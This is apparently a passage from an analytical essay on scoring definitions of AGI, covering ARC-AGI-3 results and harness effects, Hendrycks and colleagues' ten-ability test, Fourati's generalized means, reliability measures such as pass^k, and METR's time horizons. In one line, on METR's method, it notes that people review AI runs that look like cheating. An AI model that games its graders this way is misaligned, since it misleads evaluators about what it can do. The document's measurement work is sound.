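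A system could pass every task on a long list because its developer had trained it on each one. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at known tasks is therefore the wrong thing to measure, since a developer can buy as much of it as needed with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks. Leaving out several terms, his formula is the average over those tasks of

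GD / (P + E)

where GD is how far the task differs from what the system has already met, P is the relevant knowledge built into it (its priors), and E is the experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. Suppose two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar game and both start with priors worth 10 units. If one needs 10 units of practice and the other 990, the first scores GD/20 and the second GD/1000, so the first is 50 times as intelligent on this task. Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, just as with universal intelligence.

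His practical substitute is a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to get there, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. Psychologists would call the first version a static test, because it consists of one-off problems, and the games a dynamic test, because the player gets feedback and has to adapt. Legg and Hutter thought dynamic tests were better for measuring learning but expensive to run with human examiners, whose job a computer can do.

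ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, found that people could solve all the games. It published the AI scores below in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

| Date in 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March, at release | Claude Opus 4.6 (the best at the time) | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
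| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, passes on its moves and manages its memory of the game. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and ARC Prize treats its result as the figure to use when comparing models. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The last two rows show the same model on the same day with different harnesses, so the 37-point gap does not reflect progress over time.

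The right score depends on the conditions in the definition. Human players remember earlier rounds unaided, so a harness that gives a model a working memory could make the comparison fairer. But Chollet's formula counts built-in knowledge against a system, so features a developer designed around these games should lower its score. Features that help with any long task are part of the product. If a definition doesn't mention harnesses, the score could be anywhere from 62.7% to 99.9%.

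ARC Prize says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and whether it is remains in dispute. A high score is good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar games quickly. But the games are designed to avoid language and outside knowledge, so they sample only a small part of the unfamiliar work people do. For example, a new employee at a tax office has to learn the office's unwritten habits as well as its rules, and no ARC-AGI test covers that kind of learning.

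The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months also shows how quickly a test of this kind can become less useful. The games behind these scores are not fully public, so developers can't simply train on them, but they can train on games of the same type, which makes the hidden ones more familiar. A scorer who wants to measure learning has to keep finding new kinds of task, because new examples of an old kind gradually come to measure practice instead.

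### Physical tasks

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed in 2010 that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and some water, and work out how to use an appliance it had never seen. Gary Marcus listed five tests of AGI, one of which is a harder version of this task, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The other four are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols.

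The coffee test has a weakness as a measure of breadth, because a company could train a robot on thousands of kitchens until it made coffee reliably and could do nothing else. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that passing all the tasks on Marcus's list may not show that a system is AGI, though failing some of them may show that it is not.

The case for requiring such a test is that people do physical tasks, and a definition that omits them covers less than the word "general" suggests. In the invented economy used earlier, nurses and drivers, who do physical work, were 65% of the workers. The case against is that a person who is paralysed can't make coffee, and nobody thinks that makes them less generally intelligent. A robot with a weak gripper might also fail, however intelligent it is.

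Some researchers think a system needs a body to acquire certain kinds of knowledge about the world. Morris and colleagues accept that this could be true, but a body would then only be a means of reaching AGI. A system that learned the same things without a body would do the same tasks. They conclude that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI.

The example of the paralysed person suggests a better way to score this. That person could still tell somebody else how to make the coffee, and could adjust the instructions if the machine had no filter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish between acting directly and acting through other people, although they use the distinction to rate an agent's impact, not its generality. In their scheme, an agent acts in a simulated environment, a mediated one, where humans carry out what it suggests, or a physical one, where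 it handles objects itself. A system that can talk a visitor through making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen has most of the understanding that Wozniak's test is meant to measure, even though it cannot make the coffee itself.

A scorer should therefore record mediated and physical tasks separately, then choose which to count based on the definition's purpose. Somebody who wants to know when AI could replace most workers has to include physical tasks. Physical tasks matter much less to somebody worried about AI taking over AI research, because nearly all of that work happens on computers.

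### Working out a breadth score

The following procedure scores a definition in steps 1 to 4 and a system in step 5.

1. List the domains in T, using a source that is independent of the system, such as an official classification of occupations or a psychological theory of human abilities. (The ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues takes the second approach.)
2. Give the definition a grade from G.1 to G.5 and attach a performance level. If the wording supports two grades, report both.
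3. Record whether the tasks have to be unfamiliar, and how much practice the system may have.
4. Record whether physical tasks count, and whether directing a human is enough.
5. To score a system, draw tasks at random from every domain, including some that its developer has not seen, and report the share it passes at the stated level.

The table applies steps 2 to 4 to six proposals. "Blank" and "implied" mean the same as before.

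| Proposal | Grade | Unfamiliar tasks | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Above G.5, with no pass mark | Yes | Included if a program can describe them |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | G.4 | Yes, through learning new skills | Not required |
| OpenAI's Charter | G.3 to G.4 | Blank | Blank |
| Gubrud, 1997 | G.4 to G.5 | Implied by "acquire" knowledge | Yes, such as running a mine |
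| Chollet's skill acquisition | Depends on the scope chosen | Yes | Blank |
| Coffee test | G.1 to G.2 | Yes, an unknown kitchen | Yes |

The Charter's grade is an interval because most of the economic value could lie in a minority of cognitive domains. The coffee test has the lowest grade but is demanding in the other two columns, so a single number for breadth would be misleading.

Step 5 needs a fairly large sample. If a system passes 176 of 200 randomly drawn tasks, its estimated breadth is 88%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the system passes "most" tasks, but not to show whether it passes 90% of them.

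The procedure fails if anyone chooses the task list after seeing what the system can do. Suppose a system passes 60 of 100 tasks. If its developer drops 35 of the failed tasks as unrepresentative, the score rises to 92%. If a critic instead drops 40 of the passed tasks as too easy to require intelligence, the score falls to 33%. Both could be acting honestly, since most tasks have some flaw and people look harder for flaws in tasks whose results they dislike.

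Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how much each task counts. Leike and Hutter proved that, in the extreme case, someone who chooses the machine after seeing the agent can give almost the maximum score to an agent that does nothing.

A fixed list also has a weakness, because developers can tune their systems to it. Legg and Hutter give the analogy of randomness: if we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. The scorer should therefore publish in advance the rule for choosing tasks, but keep the tasks secret until the test. Domains may still have to change as work changes. When they do, the scorer should publish results on both the old and new lists, so that readers can see how much of any change in score comes from the change of list.

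## Scoring consistency across abilities

A definition can cover a wide range of tasks and still let a system fail completely at some of them. Whether such a failure matters depends on how the definition combines results. For example, suppose Ana and Tom apply for a job with ten duties, each scored out of 100. Ana scores 100 on nine duties and 0 on the tenth, so she averages 90. Tom can do all ten and averages 80. An employer who compares their averages would hire Ana, but one who compares their lowest scores would hire Tom.

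### Ways to forbid a weak spot

The simplest way to require consistency across abilities is to set q, the share of tasks a system must pass, at 100%. Any lower share allows failures, which could all fall on one ability. Suppose a task set has 1,000 equally weighted tasks, 40 of which depend on remembering something from last week. A system with no lasting memory could pass the other 960 and so meet a definition with q = 95%. A system that fails 60 unrelated tasks doesn't meet it, although most people would probably find that system less limited. An author who wants to rule out the first system but not the second has to group the tasks into abilities and set a minimum for each.

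A scorer can grade how far a definition goes in this direction. Unlike G.1 to G.5, these grades do not come from the literature.

| Grade | What the definition requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C.0 | Only a total, which a few strengths could supply | $100 billion in profits; universal intelligence |
| C.1 | A large share of tasks, with gaps allowed anywhere | OpenAI's Charter ("most") |
| C.2 | A large share, plus some named abilities that are compulsory | Competent AGI, if learning new skills is compulsory |
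| C.3 | A minimum on every ability, below the level of the comparison group | No well-known example |
| C.4 | The level of the comparison group on every ability | All human cognitive capabilities (Hassabis) |

A definition's wording is usually enough to grade how consistent it requires a system to be across abilities. If the definition comes with a numerical score, the formula also needs checking, because a system can score well despite gaps that the wording forbids.

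### A test of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score every ability. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

To turn this into a test, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), a model of human abilities. It grew out of a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people do well. The theory has three levels. The top level is one general factor, included because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and the bottom level contains dozens of narrow ones, such as repeating back a list of digits. Almost all major IQ tests that an examiner gives in person now follow this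 model.

According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard list by McGrew has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell, touch and bodily movement. They say they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors. They arrange the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each.

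| Ability | One of the things a system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top mark on US Advanced Placement exams in two sciences | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve school word problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Beat 90% of people at Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles | 0 | 7 |
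| Working memory | Answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Make up answers to fewer than 5% of factual questions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Read the hands of a clock | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
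| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Instead of setting a fixed exam, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and name pass marks on existing benchmarks. Anyone can then grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They usually treat passing a benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, and advise graders to reword the questions in case the developer has trained the system on them. They give the ten abilities equal weight partly because nobody knows which matter most in a machine. People's scores on reasoning puzzles predict their results on other tests very well, but that correlation may not hold for AI.

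Many of the points are all or nothing. A system gets the two points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks, so a system with 79% on the clock benchmark gets neither. On Raven's matrices, a system just below the human median gets zero, the same as one that solves none of the puzzles. A zero therefore means that the system missed a pass mark, not necessarily that it lacks the ability.

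GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, which is probably close to accurate. The grader presents information in one session and asks about it in a new one, with external tools switched off, and neither model had much ability to carry information between sessions. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, but no higher in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

Some accounts, including Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), give GPT-5's score as 58%. The detailed scores in Fourati's appendix add up to 57, so the higher figure probably comes from an earlier version of the results. On 19 August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a model released in 2026. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its 57% is a poor guide to how far systems have come since.

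### Whether an average hides the gaps

The total is an ordinary average of the ten ability scores, so Reynolds objected that speed could make up for missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total.

However, they count a system as AGI only if it scores 100%. The average of ten scores can reach 100% only if every score is 100%, so the definition allows no weak abilities, and its grade is C.4. The average hides gaps only when people take 57% to mean that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI. People do read it that way, and the paper encourages this by presenting the scores as a measure of progress and of the remaining gap.

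Fourati's paper is a reply to that use of the number. He argues that an average assumes *compensability*, meaning that excellence at one thing can offset failure at another. In people, abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory. In engineered systems, the weakest part often limits the whole. He therefore replaces the average with a family of *generalized means*:

AGI_p = ( (1/n) · Σ sᵢ^p )^(1/p)

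where n is the number of abilities, sᵢ is the score on ability i from 0 to 100, and p is an exponent that sets how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones. To calculate it, raise each score to the power p, average the results, and then undo the power.

- At p = 1 this is the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean.
- At p = 0 the formula does not work as written, and its limit takes over. This is the geometric mean, for which we multiply the n scores together and take the nth root.
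- At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

Fourati considers the lowest score too blunt to use alone, since it moves only when the weakest ability does. Instead, he calculates the mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

AGI_AUC = ½ · ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

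AUC stands for "area under the curve". The ½ is there because the range of exponents has a width of 2. The table compares five sets of ten scores.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Five at 90, five at 30 | 60 | 52 | 45 | 30 | 52 |
| Six at 100, four at 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Tom: ten at 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
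| Ana: nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

For the second row, the geometric mean is √(90 × 30) ≈ 52, and the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/90 + 1/30) = 45. The first three rows have the same average, so only the other columns distinguish a system that is mediocre at everything from one that lacks four abilities entirely.

GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24% by this measure, so GPT-5 no longer appears to be past the halfway point.

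### How stable the stricter score is

The stricter score, the geometric mean, depends heavily on choices that barely affect the average, such as how to handle zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny floor and reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, which has a zero for memory storage. His paper puts the floor at 10⁻⁶ for scores from 0 to 100, but the 16 fits a floor of 0.0001 points, which is 10⁻⁶ on a scale from 0 to 1. With the floor his paper describes, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 10.

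The next table starts from the ten scores that add up to 57% and changes one thing at a time. Those scores give an area of 23, slightly below the published 24, which uses the version of the scores that adds up to 58%.

| Change | Average | Area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 23 |
| Floor of 1 point instead of 0.0001 | 57 | 36 |
| Exponents from −2 to 1 | 57 | 16 |
| Exponents from 0 to 1 | 57 | 45 |
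| Memory storage and retrieval counted as one ability | 61 | 54 |
| Memory storage left off the list | 63 | 58 |
| Memory storage improved from 0 to 30 | 60 | 54 |

Only the last row describes a better system. Fourati runs the same experiment as a guess at a future "GPT-6" and correctly concludes that modest gains in the weakest ability can raise the score disproportionately, as they should in a measure of balance. But merging two kinds of memory raises the area just as much, and the merger has respectable precedent. McGrew's list of 16 abilities, as reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, has a single ability called "Long-Term Storage and Retrieval", which later versions of the theory split in two.

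The same thing happens within each ability. GPT-5 scores 70 for on-the-spot reasoning because it failed the test of adapting to changed rules, worth 1 point in 10, and lost half the points for induction. In his appendix, Fourati combines the parts of this ability with a geometric mean, which lowers the 70 to 19 with the original weights and to 5 with equal weights. He takes this as a sign that the published scores are inflated, and calls even 24% an upper bound. More likely, the geometric mean is unsuitable for pass-or-fail results, because a narrow miss then counts as a total absence of the skill.

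A strict rule for combining scores therefore makes the result depend more on which abilities are listed. If a developer persuaded everyone that memory isn't part of intelligence, GPT-5's score would rise by 6 points under the average and 35 under the area. As with breadth, the remedy is to fix the list in advance. The psychometric definition meets this requirement well because its ten abilities come from a theory older than the dispute about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates it highly for generality because nobody can narrow the list without announcing a revision.

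As outside evidence, Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. This is weak support, because the benchmarks do not measure the same quantity as the overall scores, and each benchmark's designers chose how hard to make it. In the data that Fourati collects for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, scores run from 1% on a very hard mathematics contest to 94% on an easier one, so almost any overall score would be close to some benchmark result.

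Fourati's second application of the method, to 17 benchmarks, is more informative. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets an area of 67%, against an ordinary average of 72%. The two numbers are close because none of the benchmarks tests whether a system can store new memories. Fourati accepts that a score does not measure abilities that the list omits.

The right exponent depends on how many abilities each task needs. If each task uses only one ability, a system that lacks an ability fails only the tasks that use it, so the arithmetic mean predicts its results well. If every task needs all the abilities at once, a system that lacks one fails every task, and the lowest score is the better guide. Most real tasks lie in between. Following a film takes vision, hearing and working memory, while correcting a letter mostly takes skill with language. Using a range of exponents is sensible when the mix of tasks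 is unknown, but nothing about the tasks justifies choosing −1 to 1 in particular, or giving every exponent in that range equal weight.

The area also seems too harsh on a system with perfect scores on everything except memory storage. That system gets 36, as Ana does, or 38 with Fourati's floor. A system that scores 40 on every ability gets 40, though few employers would prefer it. For most purposes, a scorer learns more from the average and the lowest score side by side (57 and 0 for GPT-5) than from any formula that blends them. Fourati recommends publishing the average alongside the area.

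### Whether tools can fill a gap

The zero for memory storage depends on the rule against tools. A critic could call that rule unfair, because a system that writes notes to a file and reads them the next day remembers the phone number.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another. In one example, developers put whole documents into the text a model can read at once, so that working memory does the job of long-term memory. In another, they connect models to search engines to make up for unreliable recall. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the first method uses a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The second retrieves facts but doesn't give the model a growing record of its own experience.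 People who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

This is a good reason to test the abilities separately. Psychologists also take away a person's notebook when they test memory, so the comparison with humans is fair within the test. But the definition requires a system to match an educated adult, and educated adults use notebooks for most of their work.

It is also hard to say where a system ends and its tools begin. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which the model sometimes writes out its reasoning before answering. Writing out the reasoning uses fluency in writing to make up for weakness in immediate logic, which fits their description of a contortion, yet they count the points. They allow search for questions on current affairs but forbid it for questions of common sense. They also suggest that a proper long-term memory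 could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's internal weights. It is not obvious why such a module would be part of the system while a file of notes would not, especially if, like Morris and colleagues, we judge a system by what it can do and not by how it does it.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, one for each harness used to test it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the Provider Adapter harness lets the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, while the Standard harness deletes it after every move. People could disagree about whether the first harness gives the model a memory aid or the second handicaps it.

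Hendrycks and colleagues predict that workarounds break down over days or weeks, and a scorer can test this. The scorer should run the memory tests on both the bare model and the product people use, with its notes and files, and then give the product some jobs that last several weeks. If the product does them as well as a person with the usual tools, a definition based on performance gives no reason to discount the result. If it loses track of the work in the second week, the prediction was right about that workaround.

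### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary together across people. A psychologist can therefore infer something about how well someone reasons from how easily they repeat back long strings of digits. The same inference doesn't work for a computer, which can store a million digits without being able to do anything else.

Ilić and Gignac looked for similar patterns in the scores of 591 AI models on 12 tests. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) discusses their study and argues that such data do not establish that the abilities of machines divide up the way CHC divides human ones, or that a pattern in today's models will hold for later ones. Comparing two families of models on the same test would first require evidence that the questions mean the same thing for both. The paper also reports that language models' scores on human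 questionnaires did not match their behavior on related tasks, and that for sexism and racism the questionnaires ranked the models in the opposite order from their behavior. This is a reason for caution in using human tests on models, but those questionnaires concern attitudes, and a model can claim to be unprejudiced much more easily than it can fake the solution to a geometry problem.

One memory retrieval test shows how the problem could arise with abilities. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. The test measures how much slower people are when the word and the ink disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues require this extra delay to be less than 90 milliseconds, as a sign that the system can name things quickly. A machine that takes two seconds over every word, whether or not it matches the ink, has no extra delay, so it would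 meet the requirement despite being slow at naming things.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They weight abilities equally because they don't know how abilities relate in machines, and they treat Raven's matrices as a measure of abstract reasoning only, where a psychologist might treat them as a sign of overall intelligence. They also concede that computers and people generate images by different processes. They prefer narrow tests because a broad task gives a system more room to succeed by an unexpected route. But the Stroop example is about as narrow as a test can be, and it still leaves room for such a route.

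The objection applies more strongly to some parts of the test than others. Finding typos in a long document is useful work, so it is worth knowing that a system can do it reliably, however it works internally. Sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing is useful only as a sign of general adaptability. A scorer should mark each item as useful in itself or useful only as a sign of adaptability, and for the second kind look for evidence that machines that pass also adapt well on other tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues present no such evidence for AI systems.

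### Whether a general system could fail

Most people would call a system general if it could run a company, prove theorems and learn any new office job in a day, even if it worked only with text. Such a text-only system could score at most 72%, because it would lose all 20 points for visual and auditory processing and 8 of the 10 for working memory.

Human examples are more persuasive because nobody doubts that the people in them are generally intelligent. A person born deaf would lose most of the points for auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude touch and movement because they want to measure the mind, and they would probably reply that their hearing tests measure what the mind does with sounds. But the mind of someone born deaf has never had sounds to work with. Many deaf people communicate in sign language, which depends on vision. This fits the definition of a capability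 contortion, a strength in one area that makes up for a weakness in another, but it isn't brittle and it lasts a lifetime. The warning about workarounds therefore applies to some of them, but not all.

Most people, even those without any disability, would fail a definition that sets a strict requirement for every ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which uses its own list of ten mental faculties, describes one profile in which a system scores above the human median on all ten, and a more demanding one in which it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Few people would meet even the first. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about 1 person in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is a rough guess, the share would be 1 in 11. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise write that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient"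 person, not merely a college-educated one. Full marks for induction alone require a result in the top 10% of people.

The test is therefore more convincing when a system passes than when it fails. A system that scores 100% would have matched a very capable person on a long list of abilities, with no obvious gap. Even then, a scorer might want to add some long projects, since the published tasks are mostly short. A system that scores 72% could be badly limited or could be general in an unfamiliar way, and the total doesn't show which.

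A definition graded C.3 would avoid some of this. Suppose it required the 10th percentile on every ability and a much higher level on average. With the same correlation of 0.5, about 60% of people would meet the minimum, compared with 9% if the minimum were the median. GPT-5 would still fail because it stored no memories. A lower minimum doesn't help the person born deaf, though, unless the definition also describes abilities by what they are used for. For example, it could require that someone "can follow a conversation between several people", whether in speech or sign language, instead of "can process sounds".

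## Scoring consistency across attempts

A definition can list every ability a system needs without specifying how often the system has to succeed. Most definitions leave this rate (r in the template) blank. Gary Marcus's definition describes it only in words, so a scorer has to work out what number those words imply.

### How reliable people are

Marcus defines AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He repeated this wording in a 2023 reply to Shane Legg, who had defined AGI as a system that does better than a typical human on virtually all cognitive tasks. Marcus thought Legg's definition lowered the standard to beating most untrained people most of the time.

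His wording can be read two ways. If "comparable to" is enough, a system may fail as often as people do. But in the same reply he points out that people are bad at multi-digit arithmetic, and that he still wouldn't buy a calculator that was merely better than the best human. He expects a calculator to be right every time, and thinks any true AGI would get such sums right.

The two readings are closer if the people in the comparison have their usual tools. An accountant with a spreadsheet almost never gets a multiplication wrong, so "comparable to human" already requires near-perfect arithmetic. It still allows the mistakes accountants make about what a client may deduct.

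The first reading needs a failure rate for skilled people, which is often missing even when they have been tested. METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated comparison of AI models on software tasks, but it calculates each task's length only from successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, notes that some tasks had no successful human attempts. Taking the failed attempts into account raises the AI models' results by 28–47%, because the tasks are harder for people than the times from successful attempts suggest.

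How often people fail also depends on the conditions. METR's professionals are new to each project and are told to work as fast as possible. Someone who knew the project and had an extra day to check the result would probably fail less often.

In an invented example, skilled people succeed at 85% of one-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks, while a system succeeds at 91% and 64%. The system is at least as reliable as people on the short tasks but not on the long ones. If the scorer had instead set r at 0.9 for all tasks, the people would have failed at both lengths.

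The table grades the success rate a definition requires. Like C.0 to C.4, these grades do not come from the literature.

| Grade | What the definition requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R.0 | No success rate, stated or implied | OpenAI's Charter |
| R.1 | At least one success in several tries | No well-known definition; suits a search for proofs |
| R.2 | Success on at least half of tries | A definition based on METR's 50% reading |
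| R.3 | Success as often as the comparison group | Marcus, "comparable to" |
| R.4 | Success on nearly every try, even where people often fail | Marcus, the calculator |

Marcus also wants an AGI to know which tasks it can't do and decline them. A success rate doesn't measure this. A system that does 80% of its tasks correctly and declines the rest has the same r as Tom, who gets 80% right and hands in the other 20% wrong, but only Tom's work has to be checked. A scorer should therefore record separately whether the definition requires a system to recognise its own failures.

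### Once in k tries, or every time

Researchers summarise repeated tries in two ways. *Pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k tries, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, these are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of eight successes in a row (0.9⁸). Its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is over 99.99%.

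Attempts at the same task are often not independent, because the cause of one failure, such as a gap in the system's knowledge, is still there on the next attempt. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The next table shows how much this lack of independence changes the results, assuming that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks.

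| System | Average success | At least once in 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5's pattern on these tasks | 50% | 67% | 33% |

If two systems have the same average success rate, the one whose failures cluster on particular tasks is much more likely to succeed on every attempt at a task, and less likely to succeed at least once. Ana is an extreme case. If her employer picks one of the ten duties at random and has her do it eight times, she has a 90% chance of succeeding all eight times, compared with 17% for Tom.

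Clustered failures also make a second try less useful as a check. Rerunning GPT-5 on a task it failed helps only if it passes that task on some attempts. A second person might be a better check, since people with different training tend to make different mistakes.

The right measure for a definition depends on how hard it is to check the system's outputs. A mathematician with software that verifies proofs can run a system a hundred times and keep a proof that works, so pass@100 is the relevant number. A hospital that lets a system send out prescriptions unchecked needs something close to pass^k for a very large k. A definition that requires autonomy, as OpenAI's Charter does, therefore implies a higher r than one that leaves a person in charge, even if neither gives a number.

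To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, this is 56/120, or 47% for that task. Averaging the success rates of all tasks first and then raising the result to the power k would ignore the clustering.

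### Measurements of AI agents in 2026

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, applied these measures to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. GPT-5, running in software called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten tries but only about 36% in all ten, so it solved about 42% only some of the time. In a separate set of three runs per task, its average success rate was 58%. It solved 45% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with the roughly 19% (0.58³) expected if every task had been equally hard.

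They then looked for the causes. Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Switching the randomness off made two small models more reliable and a third less so. Rewriting the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit helped more. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from reasonable guesses at ambiguous requests, which would probably mislead people too. A fair comparison with human reliability has to give people and models the same instructions and the same chance to ask for clarification.

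Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether AI agents are becoming more reliable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of customer service. They report that overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in assistant work.

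This finding is easy to misread because their measure of consistency gives an agent that always fails a task the same score as one that always succeeds. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², so an agent that improves from never doing a task to doing it four times in five drops from 1 to 0.36. Tom would score 0.36, and Ana would score 1 even with the duty she can't do. Rabanser and colleagues chose this measure to separate reliability from capability. But the definitions of AGI that mention reliability require dependable success, so a scorer should use pass^k. By that standard, agents may have improved more than the paper's headline suggests.

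Their results on whether agents can predict their own failures are closer to what Marcus wants. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did. The models' ability to tell which of their answers are wrong improved in customer service but not noticeably in assistant work.

Longer tasks give a system more chances to fail. If each step fails independently with probability ε, a task of T steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^T. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares this formula with 23,392 runs by ten models and concludes that most models' success rates fall faster with task length than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The formula predicts 33% for tasks about four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22%. One explanation is that an early mistake makes later steps harder.

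In the same paper, though, average success across the ten models fell less than the fourth-power rule predicts. It dropped from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the rule would give 34%, and then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest tasks. Multiplying step probabilities is therefore a poor way to predict a particular model's reliability, because the result can be too high or too low.

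### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combines task length and success rate in one measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR calculates it in four steps.

1. **Time people on each task.** The people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
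2. **Run the AI on the same tasks.** METR now makes six runs of each of more than a hundred tasks. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per task in the original work.) A program grades the results, and people review any runs that look like cheating.
3. **Fit a logistic curve.** This is an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at each task length.
4. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

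The curve in step 3 is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h50)^β)

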